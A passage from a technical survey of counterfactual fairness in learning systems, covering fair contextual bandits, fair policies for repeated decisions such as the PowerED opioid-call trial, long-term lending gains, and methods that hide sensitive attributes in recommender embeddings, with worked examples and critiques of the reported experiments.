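Huh and colleagues compared their two algorithms with CCLB, DO-LogB (Chen and colleagues' 2026 algorithm) and GLB-OMD, which has no fairness limit. They ran each experiment ten times, for 10,000 rounds each time. In the main results, their algorithms had a lower summed excess than the other three. They also had a lower penalised regret, which counts the reward from an unfair arm as zero.

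Some of the other algorithms had negative regret because they played unfair arms with higher rewards than the best fair arm. These algorithms also had more violations. In world 1 of the first example, a service that always showed the comedy would have a regret of −2,500 over 10,000 rounds and a summed excess of 5,000.

The first experiment was designed to isolate the effect of coverage. It used ten weights, a threshold of 0.05 and five arms, three of which were fair on average. One feature varied little in the observed data but a lot in the counterfactual features. Making this feature harder to observe raised V⋆ from 2.6 to 21.5 but didn't change any reward or gap, because the feature's true weight was zero. The fixed-length algorithm had more violations and a higher penalised regret as V⋆ increased, and the adaptive one did worse at the highest value. An irrelevant feature can thus make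 a service less fair if its irrelevance can't be learned from the service's data.

The second experiment adapted the 2025 hiring simulation, with 20 decisions and a threshold of 0.001. In this simulation, the sensitive attribute affects the reward only by changing an intermediate feature, which makes some decisions more or less suitable. If Huh and colleagues had held that feature fixed instead of recomputing it, every decision would have counted as fair.

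They also kept only applicants with at least 12 fair decisions. With such a strict threshold, this filter favours people for whom the attribute makes almost no difference. On average, 18 of the 20 decisions were fair, so picking at random would have been fair 90 per cent of the time. The researchers repeated the test with six thresholds from 0.00025 to 0.01, and one of their two algorithms had the lowest penalised regret each time.

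These comparisons call for caution. The fixed-length algorithm used the true weights and the features of future users to decide how long to explore, which no real service could do. CCLB's penalty for unfairness was capped at 10, but its theory requires a cap of at least 40 for a threshold of 0.05 and at least 2,000 for a threshold of 0.001. In the published version of CCLB, a higher cap also makes the penalty react faster, so the low cap may have made CCLB look less fair than it is. DO-LogB was also modified to limit the total gap instead of applying its separate limits.

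The new algorithms also used far narrower intervals than their theory requires, extending at most about a twentieth of a standard error on each side of the estimate. So in practice they kept only the arms whose estimated gaps were within the threshold. The results are therefore better evidence for a period of random exploration than for the optimistic rule.

### How this fits with the √T bounds

Several earlier papers reported bounds of order √T for similar problems. These bounds don't all conflict with the new lower bound, because some of the papers measure unfairness differently and others give the system more information.

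For CCLB, how the excess is measured matters most. Suppose the threshold is 0.10, the comedy's gap is either 0.10 or 0.11, and a documentary with no gap has an expected reward 0.001 lower. If a service shows the comedy to ten of every eleven users and the documentary to the other, its average gap is at most 0.10 in either case, so it never has to find out which gap is the true one. Over a million rounds, it loses at most 91 in reward and the net excess is never positive. But if the gap is 0.11, about 909,000 users get an unfair recommendation, and the summed excess is about 9,100. So √T can be achievable for the net excess where it isn't for the summed excess. This helps only when coverage holds, as the two-world example showed.

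In the three-arm construction, CCLB's regret bound is too weak to conflict with the lower bound. The regret bound grows as CCLB's required safety margin shrinks, and that margin can't exceed the threshold, which shrinks as the run gets longer.

In 2025, Guo, Zu and Liu proved √T bounds on both regret and violations for contextual bandits with general constraints, using a method called Optimistic³. In such problems, the system normally observes a cost each time it plays an arm, as in the work of Pacchiano and colleagues. If playing H returned even a noisy measurement of its gap, the service could check whether H was fair without playing E.

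The 2026 work of Chen and colleagues has no such measurement. Yet *Towards Fair Sequential Decision-Making* reports a regret bound for the logistic case whose leading term is similar to that for bandits without a fairness constraint, where the usual rate is √T. The stronger data condition removes the conflict because it requires every arm to reveal every weight, whereas arms H and S in the three-arm construction reveal nothing about the weight that matters.

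### When F-UCB avoids the extra cost

Huh and colleagues don't analyse F-UCB, but by the same reasoning, how easily it could learn about fairness depends on whether sex is one of the variables it uses to group its observations.

If it isn't, as with the short comedy, the same averages apply to both sexes, so men provide the data on how they would respond as women. Showing the comedy is therefore enough to reveal its gap, without a third arm.

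If sex is one of the variables, women have to provide the data. Collecting it requires nothing extra if women use the service regularly and the comedy is the best fair video for both sexes, because the service will show the comedy to women anyway. Using women's data still relies on Huang and colleagues' assumption that women with a man's other features respond as he would if he were a woman.

The loss returns if men and women prefer different videos. Suppose the threshold is 0.10 and the service knows every figure here except women's response to the comedy.

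| Video | Men's expected reward | Women's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 0.70 | 0.605 or 0.595 |
| Documentary | 0.69 | 0.75 |

The comedy is the better video for men. It is fair if the women's figure is 0.605 but not if that figure is 0.595. To separate these values by two standard errors, the service has to show the comedy to about 9,600 women. Each would have done about 0.15 better with the documentary, a total loss of roughly 1,440. Showing the comedy to women plays the same role here as arm E.

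F-UCB would cause no violations. With no data on women and the comedy, it would reject the comedy for everyone and show the documentary instead, so it would never collect that data. But if the comedy is in fact fair, every man loses 0.01, which adds up to 5,000 over 500,000 men.

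## Repeated decisions about the same person (2025–2026)

A bandit algorithm treats each user as a new arrival whose features don't depend on its earlier recommendations. That assumption fails when the same person returns every week. Last week's recommendation may have changed what the user knows or likes, and if the system chose it partly because of the user's sex, this week's features reflect that choice. In January 2025, Wang and colleagues, including Joshua Loftus, who co-wrote the 2017 definition, extended counterfactual fairness to such cases. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues, most of them from the same team, relaxed the earlier method's main assumption. Both methods learn a policy from recorded data, so they don't limit violations while a live system explores.

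### Fair actions in a Markov decision process

The standard model for repeated decisions is a Markov decision process. At each step a person is in some state, such as the number of channels they follow or the pain they report. The system takes an action, a reward follows, and the person moves to a new state. The new state and the reward depend on the current state and action, but not on anything earlier. Wang and colleagues add a sensitive attribute that never changes and can affect every state and reward. If that attribute is sex, it can influence a user's state in week 2 either directly or through the user's state or the system's action in week 1.

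Their motivating case is PowerED, a trial of weekly phone calls to patients at risk of harm from opioids. Each week an algorithm used the patient's reports to choose between recorded calls and a conversation with a counsellor. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions for cultural reasons, despite being more sensitive to pain. An algorithm that uses such reports without adjusting for this difference could give Hispanic patients fewer conversations with a counsellor, even if ethnicity is not one of its inputs.

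Let S be the sensitive attribute, and let hₜ be everything recorded about a person by step t: the attribute, the states so far, and the earlier actions and rewards. A policy is counterfactually fair at step t if

P( Aₜ(S←s′) = a | hₜ ) = P( Aₜ(S←s) = a | hₜ )

for every action a and every other value s′. As in the 2017 definition, we infer the noise, change the attribute and recompute what follows. Here the recomputation runs through every step since the beginning, and it keeps the past actions as they actually were. The condition concerns which action the person gets, not how much they gain from it.

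### Reconstructing two weeks

Suppose a man follows five technology channels in week 1. As before, the equation is X₁ = U₁ + 1 for men and X₁ = U₁ for women, so his U₁ is 4. The service shows him a coding tutorial, and in week 2 he follows seven channels. The equation for week 2 is

X₂ = 0.5·X₁ + 2·A₁ + M + U₂,

where A₁ is 1 if the service showed the tutorial, and M is 1 for men and 0 for women.

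| | As a man | As a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Channels in week 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Channels in week 2 before noise | 5.5 | 4 |
| Noise in week 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Channels in week 2 | 7 | 5.5 |

The noise U₂ is the part the equation leaves unexplained, 7 − 5.5 = 1.5. We calculate the figure for a woman from the reconstructed four channels, not the observed five, and add the same noise. The week 2 difference of 1.5 is a direct effect of 1 plus 0.5 that comes through week 1.

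This works because the noise is additive, so it shifts the state by the same amount for everyone. Wang and colleagues estimate the rest of the equation from the records, using a neural network in their experiments. They also assume that no hidden factor affects both the choice of action and the next state. They consider this assumption safe for PowerED, where the algorithm could use only what it observed.

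Adjusting each week separately, by subtracting the average difference between men and women, is simpler but can give badly wrong results if the old system treated the sexes differently. In one of Wang and colleagues' simulations, the recorded policy chose the treatment for about 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other. If the service had shown the tutorial to men and women at those rates, men would follow 2.7 more channels on average in week 2. Of that difference, 1.5 would come from the effects above and 1.2 from more men seeing the tutorial. The simple adjustment would therefore estimate that the man would follow 4.3 channels as a woman, although he would follow 5.5 as a woman after the same tutorial.

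### One policy for every week

Wang and colleagues then put the reconstructed states in a list with a fixed order. The man's state in week 2 becomes (7, 5.5), meaning seven channels as a man and 5.5 as a woman. A woman with the same noise who saw the same tutorial follows 5.5 channels, and her list is also (7, 5.5). The list doesn't show which number is real, so a policy that uses only the list has to treat the two users alike.

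They also reconstruct the rewards and average them, weighting each by its group's share of the population. Suppose the reward is the share of a video that the user watches, with an expected value of 0.1·X₂. If the man watches 0.8 of it, his reward is 0.1 above the expected 0.7. Had he been a woman, his expected reward would have been 0.55 and his actual reward 0.55 + 0.1 = 0.65. If half the users are men, the averaged reward is 0.725. Fairness requires only the combined states. They average the rewards so that the policy is optimized for total reward across the whole population.

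The combined states and averaged rewards form an ordinary Markov decision process, so existing learning methods work on them. Wang and colleagues use fitted Q iteration, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. For every recorded step, it adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best next action, fits a function to the totals, and repeats with the improved function. Their experiments use a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward next week counts 90 per cent as much as one today.

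They prove that if the process itself doesn't change over time, the best policy of this type is stationary. It applies the same rule every week and needs only the latest combined state. This makes learning much easier because, with 207 patients and 12 weeks, the method can pool nearly 2,500 patient-weeks to learn one rule instead of learning 12 rules from 207 patients each. Once in use, the system has to store each person's reconstructed states, because it needs last week's state to work out this week's.

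### If the earlier decisions were unfair

Holding past actions fixed can preserve the effects of discrimination. Suppose the old system showed the man the tutorial because he is a man, and didn't show it to a woman with exactly the same noise because she is a woman. She follows 3.5 channels in week 2. If she were a man and still hadn't seen the tutorial, she would follow 5, so her combined state is (5, 3.5). His combined state is (7, 5.5).

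A new policy might offer an advanced course to users whose two numbers average at least 6. The man's average is 6.25 and the woman's is 4.25, so he gets the offer and she doesn't. Both decisions are fair under the definition, although the users differ only in their sex and in how the old system treated them because of it.

Wang and colleagues describe their definition as an extension of the path-dependent version from 2017, and assume that past actions can't be undone. They considered letting those actions change with the attribute, but then the fairness of a new policy would depend on how the old policy made its decisions. That dependence is awkward in a general definition, but it is what matters to the woman in the example, who would have seen the tutorial if she had been a man.

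They also give a stricter definition, which requires the same distribution of actions whatever the earlier actions were. The man and the woman would then have to get the same offer. But the rule also applies to two men, one of whom saw the tutorial because of a coin toss. The policy would have to ignore that he may be ready for the advanced course when the other man isn't. In a clinic, it would have to ignore any improvement that the model attributes to earlier treatment. Wang and colleagues accept that the stricter definition leads to lower rewards.

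The choice matters most for users with a history in the old system. If a fair policy has made every decision since a user first arrived, changing the user's sex wouldn't have changed the chances of any earlier action, so there is no past discrimination to preserve.

### Matching percentiles

Additive noise is a strong assumption because it rules out any difference in spread. Suppose that in week 2, men with a certain history follow between four and eight channels, spread evenly, and women with the corresponding reconstructed history follow between three and five. A man with seven channels is 1 above the men's average of 6, so the additive method puts him 1 above the women's average of 4, at 5 channels. It puts a man with eight channels at 6, which no woman with that history reaches.

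Zhang and colleagues match percentiles instead. The man with seven channels is at the 75th percentile for men, and the 75th percentile for women is 4.5. To reconstruct a whole history, they repeat three operations at each step:

1. Find the person's percentile among people with the same attribute, previous state and previous action.
2. Switch to the distribution for the other attribute value, using the reconstructed previous state and the same action.
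3. Read off the value at the same percentile.

They do the same for rewards, then combine the states and average the rewards as before. In most of their experiments, they estimate 99 percentiles for each feature.

This is correct if each feature and the reward always increase with a single noise term of their own. Additive noise meets this condition, so the new method covers every case the old one does, and more. Zhang and colleagues consider the condition plausible when the noise is something like a patient's actual pain and the state is the pain the patient reports, but less plausible when a hidden factor has opposite effects in different groups. In the earlier example where X = 10 − U for women, percentile matching would give the man with U = 4 a value of 4 as a woman instead of the true 6, and, as before, more data wouldn't reveal the error.

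### What the bounds cover

Both papers bound the total discounted reward lost compared with the best policy of this type. Wang and colleagues' bound has three parts: errors in the reconstructed states and rewards, errors from fitting the value function to limited data, and an error from stopping the iterations early. The second shrinks roughly like one over the square root of the number of recorded steps, but the first shrinks only if the reconstruction improves. Both also contain a factor of 1/(1 − γ)³, where γ is the discount. With γ = 0.9 this factor is 1,000, so the bounds are useful only when the errors are very small.

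The bound on unfairness depends on how many people are close to a tie. Suppose a policy chooses a live call over a recorded one when the live call's estimated value is higher. An error of 0.1 in each estimate can change the choice only for patients whose two true values are within 0.2 of each other. Wang and colleagues assume that the share of people within any small distance ε of a tie is at most on the order of ε^α. If α is 1, halving all the errors halves the bound.

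Both results also require the recorded data to vary enough in every direction that affects the value function. This requirement is much like the coverage condition of Huh and colleagues, applied to combined states and actions.

Wang and colleagues use a single bound on the reconstruction error for all steps. Zhang and colleagues let the error vary by step, since a mistake in week 1 affects the reconstruction of week 2. Their bound on lost value discounts later mistakes. Their bound on unfairness applies to each step separately, without a discount, so it may be looser for a patient's twelfth call than for the first.

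Both results limit only the average difference in actions across people, rather than giving the kind of per-round guarantee that F-UCB is designed to provide. A low average still allows a few people to get very different treatment because of their sex. The bounds also contain unspecified constants, so a hospital can't use them to calculate how many patients' records it needs.

### Simulations

Both papers measure unfairness as the share of decisions that would change if the person's attribute were different, with past actions held fixed. A score of 0 means perfect fairness, and 1 means that every decision would change. The score doesn't measure how much a change matters to the person.

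Wang and colleagues simulated between 100 and 2,000 people over ten steps. Their method became fairer as the number of people grew, and it stayed reasonably fair when they strengthened the effect of the attribute. A policy that used every variable, including the attribute, earned the most reward but was very unfair. Leaving out the attribute still left a lot of unfairness, which grew with the attribute's effect on the states.

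Zhang and colleagues found that the two reconstruction methods did about equally well with additive noise. When the noise wasn't additive, the older method was less fair, earned less reward, and gave erratic results from one run to the next. With 1,000 people and 20 steps, percentile matching had an unfairness of 0.011 in the additive simulation and 0.038 in the non-additive one. At 0.038, the average person would get a different action in about 0.8 of the 20 steps.

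With 500 people and non-additive noise, a cruder reconstruction that used nine percentiles instead of 99 raised unfairness from 0.044 to 0.085 but improved the average value from −3.30 to −3.19.

Four other simulations deliberately violated the paper's assumptions. In two, the feature didn't always increase with its noise, and in the other two, more than one noise term affected it. Unfairness stayed at about 0.1 or below in one simulation of each pair and rose mildly in the other. None tested the hardest case for percentile matching, in which the effect of the noise is simply reversed for one group.

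In another test, percentile matching came closer to demographic parity than any other method except random choice. We would expect this from the derivation in the section on group criteria, because the sensitive attribute shared no causes with anything else in these simulations.

### Calls to patients at risk from opioids

The PowerED data cover 207 patients over 12 weeks. Each week a patient got one of three calls: a recorded interactive call of less than five minutes, a recorded call of five to ten minutes, or a 20-minute live call with a counsellor. The state consists of two weekly scores, for pain and for how much it interferes with daily life. The reward is 7 minus a score for self-reported risky opioid use. Both papers tested education, age, sex and ethnicity separately, splitting each into two groups.

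Wang and colleagues got the following results. The first number in each cell is unfairness and the second is value.

| Method | Education | Age | Sex | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All variables | 0.44 / 57.09 | 0.59 / 57.29 | 0.61 / 57.20 | 0.39 / 56.87 |
| Attribute left out | 0.10 / 57.01 | 0.10 / 57.21 | 0.08 / 56.96 | 0.21 / 57.00 |
| Random choice | 0.00 / 56.61 | 0.00 / 56.66 | 0.00 / 56.53 | 0.00 / 56.54 |
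| Additive noise | 0.06 / 57.05 | 0.08 / 57.11 | 0.07 / 56.95 | 0.16 / 56.93 |

The policy that used all variables tended to favour patients who were younger, better educated, non-Hispanic or male. Leaving out the attribute produced most of the improvement, reducing unfairness from 0.51 to 0.12 on average across the four attributes. Reconstructing the states reduced it further to 0.09.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with three more methods. FLAP and ECOCF were designed for single decisions, and the researchers adapted them to work week by week.

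| Method | Education | Age | Sex | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All variables | 0.45 / 57.25 | 0.35 / 57.35 | 0.66 / 57.49 | 0.46 / 57.26 |
| Attribute left out | 0.17 / 57.38 | 0.13 / 57.47 | 0.06 / 57.49 | 0.17 / 57.36 |
| Random choice | 0.00 / 57.04 | 0.00 / 57.04 | 0.00 / 57.02 | 0.00 / 56.92 |
| FLAP | 0.17 / 57.33 | 0.17 / 57.37 | 0.14 / 57.48 | 0.20 / 57.27 |
| ECOCF | 0.16 / 57.30 | 0.15 / 57.43 | 0.14 / 57.44 | 0.20 / 57.21 |
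| Additive noise | 0.14 / 57.28 | 0.10 / 57.36 | 0.07 / 57.37 | 0.18 / 57.19 |
| Percentile matching | 0.11 / 57.27 | 0.10 / 57.41 | 0.09 / 57.28 | 0.10 / 57.26 |

Percentile matching helped most with ethnicity, where the additive method did no better than leaving the attribute out. For sex, leaving it out was the fairest option apart from random choice. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sex may have little to do with the pain scores, so errors in the reconstruction add more unfairness than the reconstruction removes. Even an unfairness of 0.10 means that the average patient would get a different kind of call in about 1.2 of the 12 weeks.

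Fairness appears to lower the estimated outcome very little here, but mainly because the choice of call made so little difference to it. With a discount of 0.9, a value of 57 corresponds to about 5.7 points a week. The largest advantage of any policy over random choice in either table is 0.67, or less than 0.07 points a week. In the 2026 analysis, the values also varied more between repeated runs than between methods. In every column of the second table, leaving out the attribute gave a value at least as high as using all variables, which is hard to explain except by estimation error. These results therefore provide little evidence about how much fairness would lower outcomes where the choice of treatment matters more.

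The unfairness scores are estimates too, because nobody observed these patients with a different sex or ethnicity. Wang and colleagues calculated their scores from a model with additive noise, and Zhang and colleagues used percentile matching. Each group therefore evaluated its method partly using that method's assumptions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are only as accurate as the reconstruction.

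They therefore also fitted a simulator to the PowerED data, so that they knew the true counterfactuals, and trained each method on 1,000 simulated patients. Apart from random choice, percentile matching was the fairest method for three attributes, scoring 0.109 for education, 0.099 for sex and 0.113 for age, compared with 0.133, 0.117 and 0.140 for the additive method. For ethnicity, percentile matching was less fair (0.091) than leaving the attribute out (0.083) or FLAP (0.053). This is stronger evidence than the analysis of the real patients, and it supports the more modest conclusion that reconstruction helps when the attribute strongly affects the state but can do harm when it doesn't.

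The same pattern appears in a second dataset, which follows 1,565 medical interns in the United States for 26 weeks, with a weekly choice of whether to send a phone notification meant to improve their mood. The policy that used all variables had an unfairness score of 0.14 for sex. Leaving sex out reduced this to 0.07, and the four more elaborate methods scored 0.05 or 0.06.

### Learning from records

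In PowerED, an algorithm chose calls for real patients while it was still learning. Zhang and colleagues report that it left out the sensitive attribute, and their results suggest that this was often not enough to ensure fairness. The new methods can use those patients' records to treat later patients more fairly, but the first patients had already received their calls. Neither paper limits or counts fairness violations during data collection.

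Under this definition, a service could avoid violations in that period by choosing actions at random, since the choice then can't depend on anyone's sex. Zhang and colleagues collect their simulated training data this way. Random choice also resembles the first phase of Huh and colleagues' algorithms, although a random arm can violate that paper's limit on expected rewards. Early users would still get worse choices so that the service could learn. Once the service started using what it had learned, errors in the reconstruction could make its decisions unfair again. Neither paper analyses a system that keeps learning after deployment.

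The methods also consider each patient independently, although the trial was meant to save counsellors' time. If a clinic can make only 20 live calls a week, calling one patient means not calling another. Zhang and colleagues leave such limits to future work.

### Equal gains in the long run

A policy can give people the same actions regardless of sex and still let men and women drift apart. Suppose each loan from a bank raises a man's credit score by 10 points and a woman's by 6. If everyone gets three loans, men gain 30 points and women 18. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, address this kind of difference. Lu Zhang had also worked on F-UCB. Their criterion, qualification gain parity, requires the average total gain to be the same in both groups:

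E[ V(π, s⁺) ] = E[ V(π, s⁻) ],

where V is the total improvement a person can expect under policy π if an intervention sets the attribute to s⁺ or s⁻. It uses interventions, but it is a group criterion because it compares averages.

To find the source of a difference, they compare the actual policy with two imaginary ones. Under the first, the bank never lends. Under the second, people move between states as they do under the actual policy, but at each step we count only the gain they would have had without a loan. Suppose the average gains are:

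| Policy | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loans | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Actual states, but no gain from the current loan | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Actual policy | 15 | 8 | 7 |

The total difference of 7 consists of a direct effect of 4, a delayed effect of 2, and a spurious effect of 1, which would exist even if the bank never lent. Chen and colleagues used "spurious" differently, for associations that come from shared causes.

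The direct effect is closely related to benefit fairness, which Plecko and Bareinboim proposed in 2023. Benefit fairness requires that people in different groups have the same chance of treatment if they would gain equally from it. Suppose a bank lends with probability 0.8 to people who would gain 10 points and with probability 0.2 to people who would gain 2. If half of group A and a quarter of group B would gain 10 points, and the rest would gain 2, the average gain per round is 4.2 points in group A and 2.3 in group B. The policy satisfies benefit fairness, but the direct effect is 1.9. It would be zero if the two groups had the same mix of people.

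Lear and Zhang trained lending policies in a simulator, with repayment rates based on two real loan datasets. In one version, the bank's objective included a penalty for unequal gains. A second version also penalised violations of benefit fairness. In all three settings, both versions produced a smaller difference in gains than an ordinary profit-maximising policy and two earlier fairness methods. The first version stayed fairly competitive on profit, while the second tended to earn less. Training changed the direct effect more than the delayed one. Because the penalties only discourage unfairness, neither version sets a limit on it for any person or round.

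Equal gains and equal decisions can be incompatible. In the example with three loans each, women would need five loans for every three that men get to gain as much as men, so decisions about some people would have to depend on their sex. Earlier work that Lear and Zhang cite also found that forbidding any direct effect of the attribute on decisions can hinder long-term fairness.

Equal gains also leave existing differences in place. If women start 50 points behind and both groups gain 30, women are still 50 points behind. Lear and Zhang therefore give an extended version that counts the initial difference as part of the total, so the group that starts behind has to gain more. In simulations based on the two loan datasets, policies trained this way brought the groups' credit scores closer together than the other methods did.

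## The same recommendation or the same benefit (2021–2026)

F-UCB and CCLB limit how much a user's expected reward may depend on an attribute such as sex. Many recommender-system researchers instead require the recommended list to stay the same if the attribute changes. Zhang and colleagues' condition for repeated decisions also applies to actions rather than benefits. If men and women benefit from different items, a service can't always give them the same recommendations and also the same benefit.

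### When the two requirements conflict

Suppose a service has two items with the following expected rewards, and changing a user's sex changes none of their other features.

| Item | Men's expected reward | Women's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

If everyone gets item 1, the recommendation doesn't depend on sex, but every user has a gap of 0.2. If men get item 1 and women get item 2, everyone has an expected reward of 0.8, but each user would get the other item if their sex were different.

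The second policy has no gap if the item changes with the user's sex. The formulas for F-UCB and CCLB hold the item fixed, so they compare a man who gets item 1 with a woman who also gets item 1. By those formulas, both items have a gap of 0.2 for everyone. With a threshold of 0.10, giving each user the item that suits them best would count as unfair.

*Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data* (2023) distinguished the fairness of actions from the fairness of their outcomes. In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out when a policy can satisfy both, for decisions with two options. Their version of outcome fairness lets the action change with the attribute.

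To satisfy action fairness, the service must give item 1 to men and women with the same probability, p. If the two items have gaps g₁ and g₂, the expected gap is then

p·g₁ + (1 − p)·g₂.

A p between 0 and 1 can make this zero only if the gaps have opposite signs or at least one is zero, so no p works if both items favour men. In the example, the gaps are +0.2 and −0.2, so a fair coin toss satisfies both requirements and gives everyone an expected reward of 0.7. With gaps of +0.3 and −0.1, p would have to be 0.25.

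Outcome fairness alone is easier to achieve, because the service can recommend the two items with different probabilities to men and women. Each sex's expected reward can then be anywhere between its rewards for the two items, so the service can equalise expected rewards if the men's and women's ranges overlap. If the items' rewards are 0.8 and 0.9 for men and 0.5 and 0.6 for women, no policy can give both sexes the same expected reward.

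When no policy can satisfy both requirements, Bian and colleagues look for compromises in which neither kind of unfairness can fall without the other rising, and choose the one with the highest expected reward. But if some policy satisfies both requirements exactly, it is the only candidate left, and the method selects it however low its reward. In the two-item example, the method would choose the coin toss, which gives everyone 0.7, even though recommending different items to men and women would give everyone 0.8.

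Bian and colleagues tested the method on two stored datasets. The first covers 18,276 Belgian motor insurance customers, whom the insurer classifies as high or low risk. The value is the company's revenue, and the outcome that should be fair is the customer's welfare. The second covers 335 students who applied to an entrepreneurship programme, and the value is the chance of working for a start-up afterwards. The table gives their results for counterfactual fairness, with unfairness measured as an average squared difference, so lower scores are better.

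| Policy | Insurance: value | Action unfairness | Outcome unfairness | Training: value | Action unfairness | Outcome unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | −9.38 | 0.38 | 1.10 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Fair actions only | −10.40 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Fair outcomes only | −10.23 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Both | −10.18 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

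In the insurance data, equal actions still left a lot of outcome unfairness. Aiming only for fair outcomes did almost as well on every measure as aiming for both fair outcomes and equal actions. The revenue loss was 0.80, which the authors call modest, although the best and worst policies in the table differ by only 1.02. The dataset contains no premiums, so the authors generated them and adjusted them for gender, which introduced some of the unfairness.

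In the training data, the policy that aimed only for fair actions was fairer on both measures than the policy that aimed for both. The combined method can miss such a policy because it allows a margin of error when identifying the fairest compromises, then picks the one with the highest value. With no limit on places, the best policy was to admit everyone, which treats men and women alike. The conflict arose only after the researchers capped admissions at 179.

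### Removing the attribute from what the system learns

What people watch or buy often reveals their sex, so leaving sex out of the data isn't enough, as in the car insurance example. Many recommenders turn each user's history into an embedding, a list of numbers they use to predict how much the user will like each item. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation*, try to remove information about sex from the embedding. They call a recommender counterfactually fair if changing a user's sex, while holding fixed the features that don't depend on it, would not change the probability of any top-N list.

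Their method trains two neural networks against each other. A filter changes the embedding, and a classifier tries to predict the user's sex from the result. The filter learns to minimise

recommendation error − λ·(classifier's error),

where λ sets the weight on hiding the attribute. If λ is too large, the filter can give everyone the same embedding, which hides sex perfectly but makes personal recommendations impossible.

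Users can choose which attributes to hide. One version of the method trains a separate filter for every combination, which takes seven filters for three attributes and 1,023 for ten. The other trains one filter per attribute and averages their outputs.

Li and colleagues measure success by training new classifiers on the filtered embeddings of 80 per cent of users and testing them on the rest. They report the AUC, which for gender is the chance that a classifier correctly identifies the woman when given a random man and a random woman. Guessing gives 0.5. On MovieLens, a dataset of about a million film ratings by 6,040 users, filters for a standard recommender reduced the AUC from 0.77 to 0.54 for gender and from 0.84 to 0.56 for age.

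The recommendations became slightly less accurate. With another standard recommender, a film the user had rated appeared among the top five of 101 candidates 64.7 per cent of the time before filtering and 63.1 per cent after the filter hid gender. The loss was sometimes larger on a small insurance dataset, where one recommender put the right product in its top three 68.2 per cent of the time before filtering and 62.8 per cent after.

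*A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) discusses this method and F-UCB under the same definition of counterfactual fairness, although this method restricts the list and F-UCB restricts the reward.

### Recommenders built on language models

*Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (Cui, Wang and Ning, 2026) applies a similar idea to a recommender built on the language model Llama 3.2. The prompt contains a list of films a user has watched and a question about which they would like next. The model converts the prompt into a long list of numbers, which the method edits before the model answers.

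1. It trains a simple classifier to predict the attribute from the numbers.
2. It removes the combination of numbers that the classifier relies on. If the classifier uses three times the first number minus the second, the method deletes that combination and keeps everything independent of it.
3. It repeats this until a test classifier can no longer predict the attribute well.

A simple classifier can miss complicated patterns, so the researchers first add 4,096 random wave-like functions of the original numbers. When they hide several attributes at once, they also add small trainable modules that restore some of the lost accuracy.

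Like Li and colleagues, they define fairness as an unchanged distribution of lists. They consider it infeasible to try every counterfactual prompt, so they measure the counterfactual leakage gap, the average distance between the AUC and 0.5. For example, an AUC of 0.72 is a gap of 22 points.

On MovieLens, hiding gender reduced the leakage from 21.9 points to 0.9, but the share of correct first choices fell from 58 to 40 per cent. UP5, an earlier method, had 27 per cent correct and a leakage of 4.2 points. When Cui and colleagues hid gender, age and occupation together, 56 per cent of first choices were correct and the average leakage was only 0.17 points. Hiding more attributes should not normally improve accuracy, so the improvement probably comes from the extra modules they designed for several attributes. On the insurance data, with three attributes hidden, UP5's first choice was correct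 82 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for Cui and colleagues' method.

### Why a failed prediction is only indirect evidence

Both papers define fairness by what would happen to an individual user, but they measure whether a classifier can tell groups of users apart. A recommender can pass that test and still be unfair to everyone. If it followed the university's admission rule, it would give men with profile P and women with profile Q an embedding of 1, and everyone else an embedding of 0. Each embedding would be equally common in both sexes, so no classifier could predict sex from it, but every user's embedding would change if their sex were different.

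Li and colleagues prove that with perfect training, filtered embeddings have the same distribution for men and women. This is a group criterion with the same weakness as demographic parity.

A fair recommender can also fail the test. When advertising produced the music service's mix of profiles, the service's choice of music was counterfactually fair, but a classifier given only the profile would have an AUC of 0.75.

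The result also depends on the classifier, because Li and colleagues test the embeddings with classifiers of the same design as those they trained the filter to defeat. A more powerful classifier might find information that these miss. Conversely, a classifier may detect a user's sex from numbers in the embedding that hardly affect the recommendations.

Even removing all information about a sensitive attribute doesn't ensure equal benefits. In the two-item example, a service that has no information about its users' sex and recommends item 1 still leaves every user with a gap in benefit.

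A more direct test is to change the attribute and see whether the recommendation changes. In *Selective Post-hoc Bias Mitigation via Counterfactual Sensitivity* (2026), Shithy, Stratigi and Stefanidis applied this test to a simple model that uses age, gender, occupation and film genre to predict whether a MovieLens user will like a film. Changing gender alone changed 4.32 per cent of the predictions. The test detects only direct use of gender, so a model without that input would score zero even if it inferred gender from occupation.

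When a prediction changes with gender, Shithy and colleagues then replace it with the prediction for the other gender. They report that only 2.33 per cent remain sensitive, but their published rule can't produce that improvement. If the model predicts "like" for a man and "dislike" for the same person as a woman, the rule swaps the two answers, and they still differ. Repeating the test should therefore still give 4.32 per cent.

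### The effect of showing a link

Li and Zou (2026), in *COPF*, use the word "counterfactual" differently. They study services that suggest links, such as people to follow. The counterfactual concerns whether the service showed a suggestion, and the user's sex stays as it is. For each group s, the benefit of a suggestion is

τₛ = average of [ Y(shown) − Y(not shown) ] in group s,

where Y is 1 if the link forms and 0 if not. Suppose showing a suggestion raises the chance of a link from 2 to 16 per cent for men and from 2 to 12 per cent for women. The benefits are 0.14 and 0.10, and the gap is 0.04. This is a group criterion. A service could satisfy it with suggestions that help nobody, so Li and Zou add a minimum benefit for each group.

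Their counterfactual is easier to measure than one about sex, because a service can randomly decide whether to show a link but can't randomly assign a user's sex. Their system picks suggestions at random in some rounds, and in every round it records each candidate's probability of appearing. If it chooses at random 20 per cent of the time and fills ten places from 201 candidates, every candidate has at least about a 1 per cent chance of appearing.

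The system combines these probabilities with a model's predictions. Let m be the predicted chance that a link forms if shown, and e the probability that the service shows it. The estimate is

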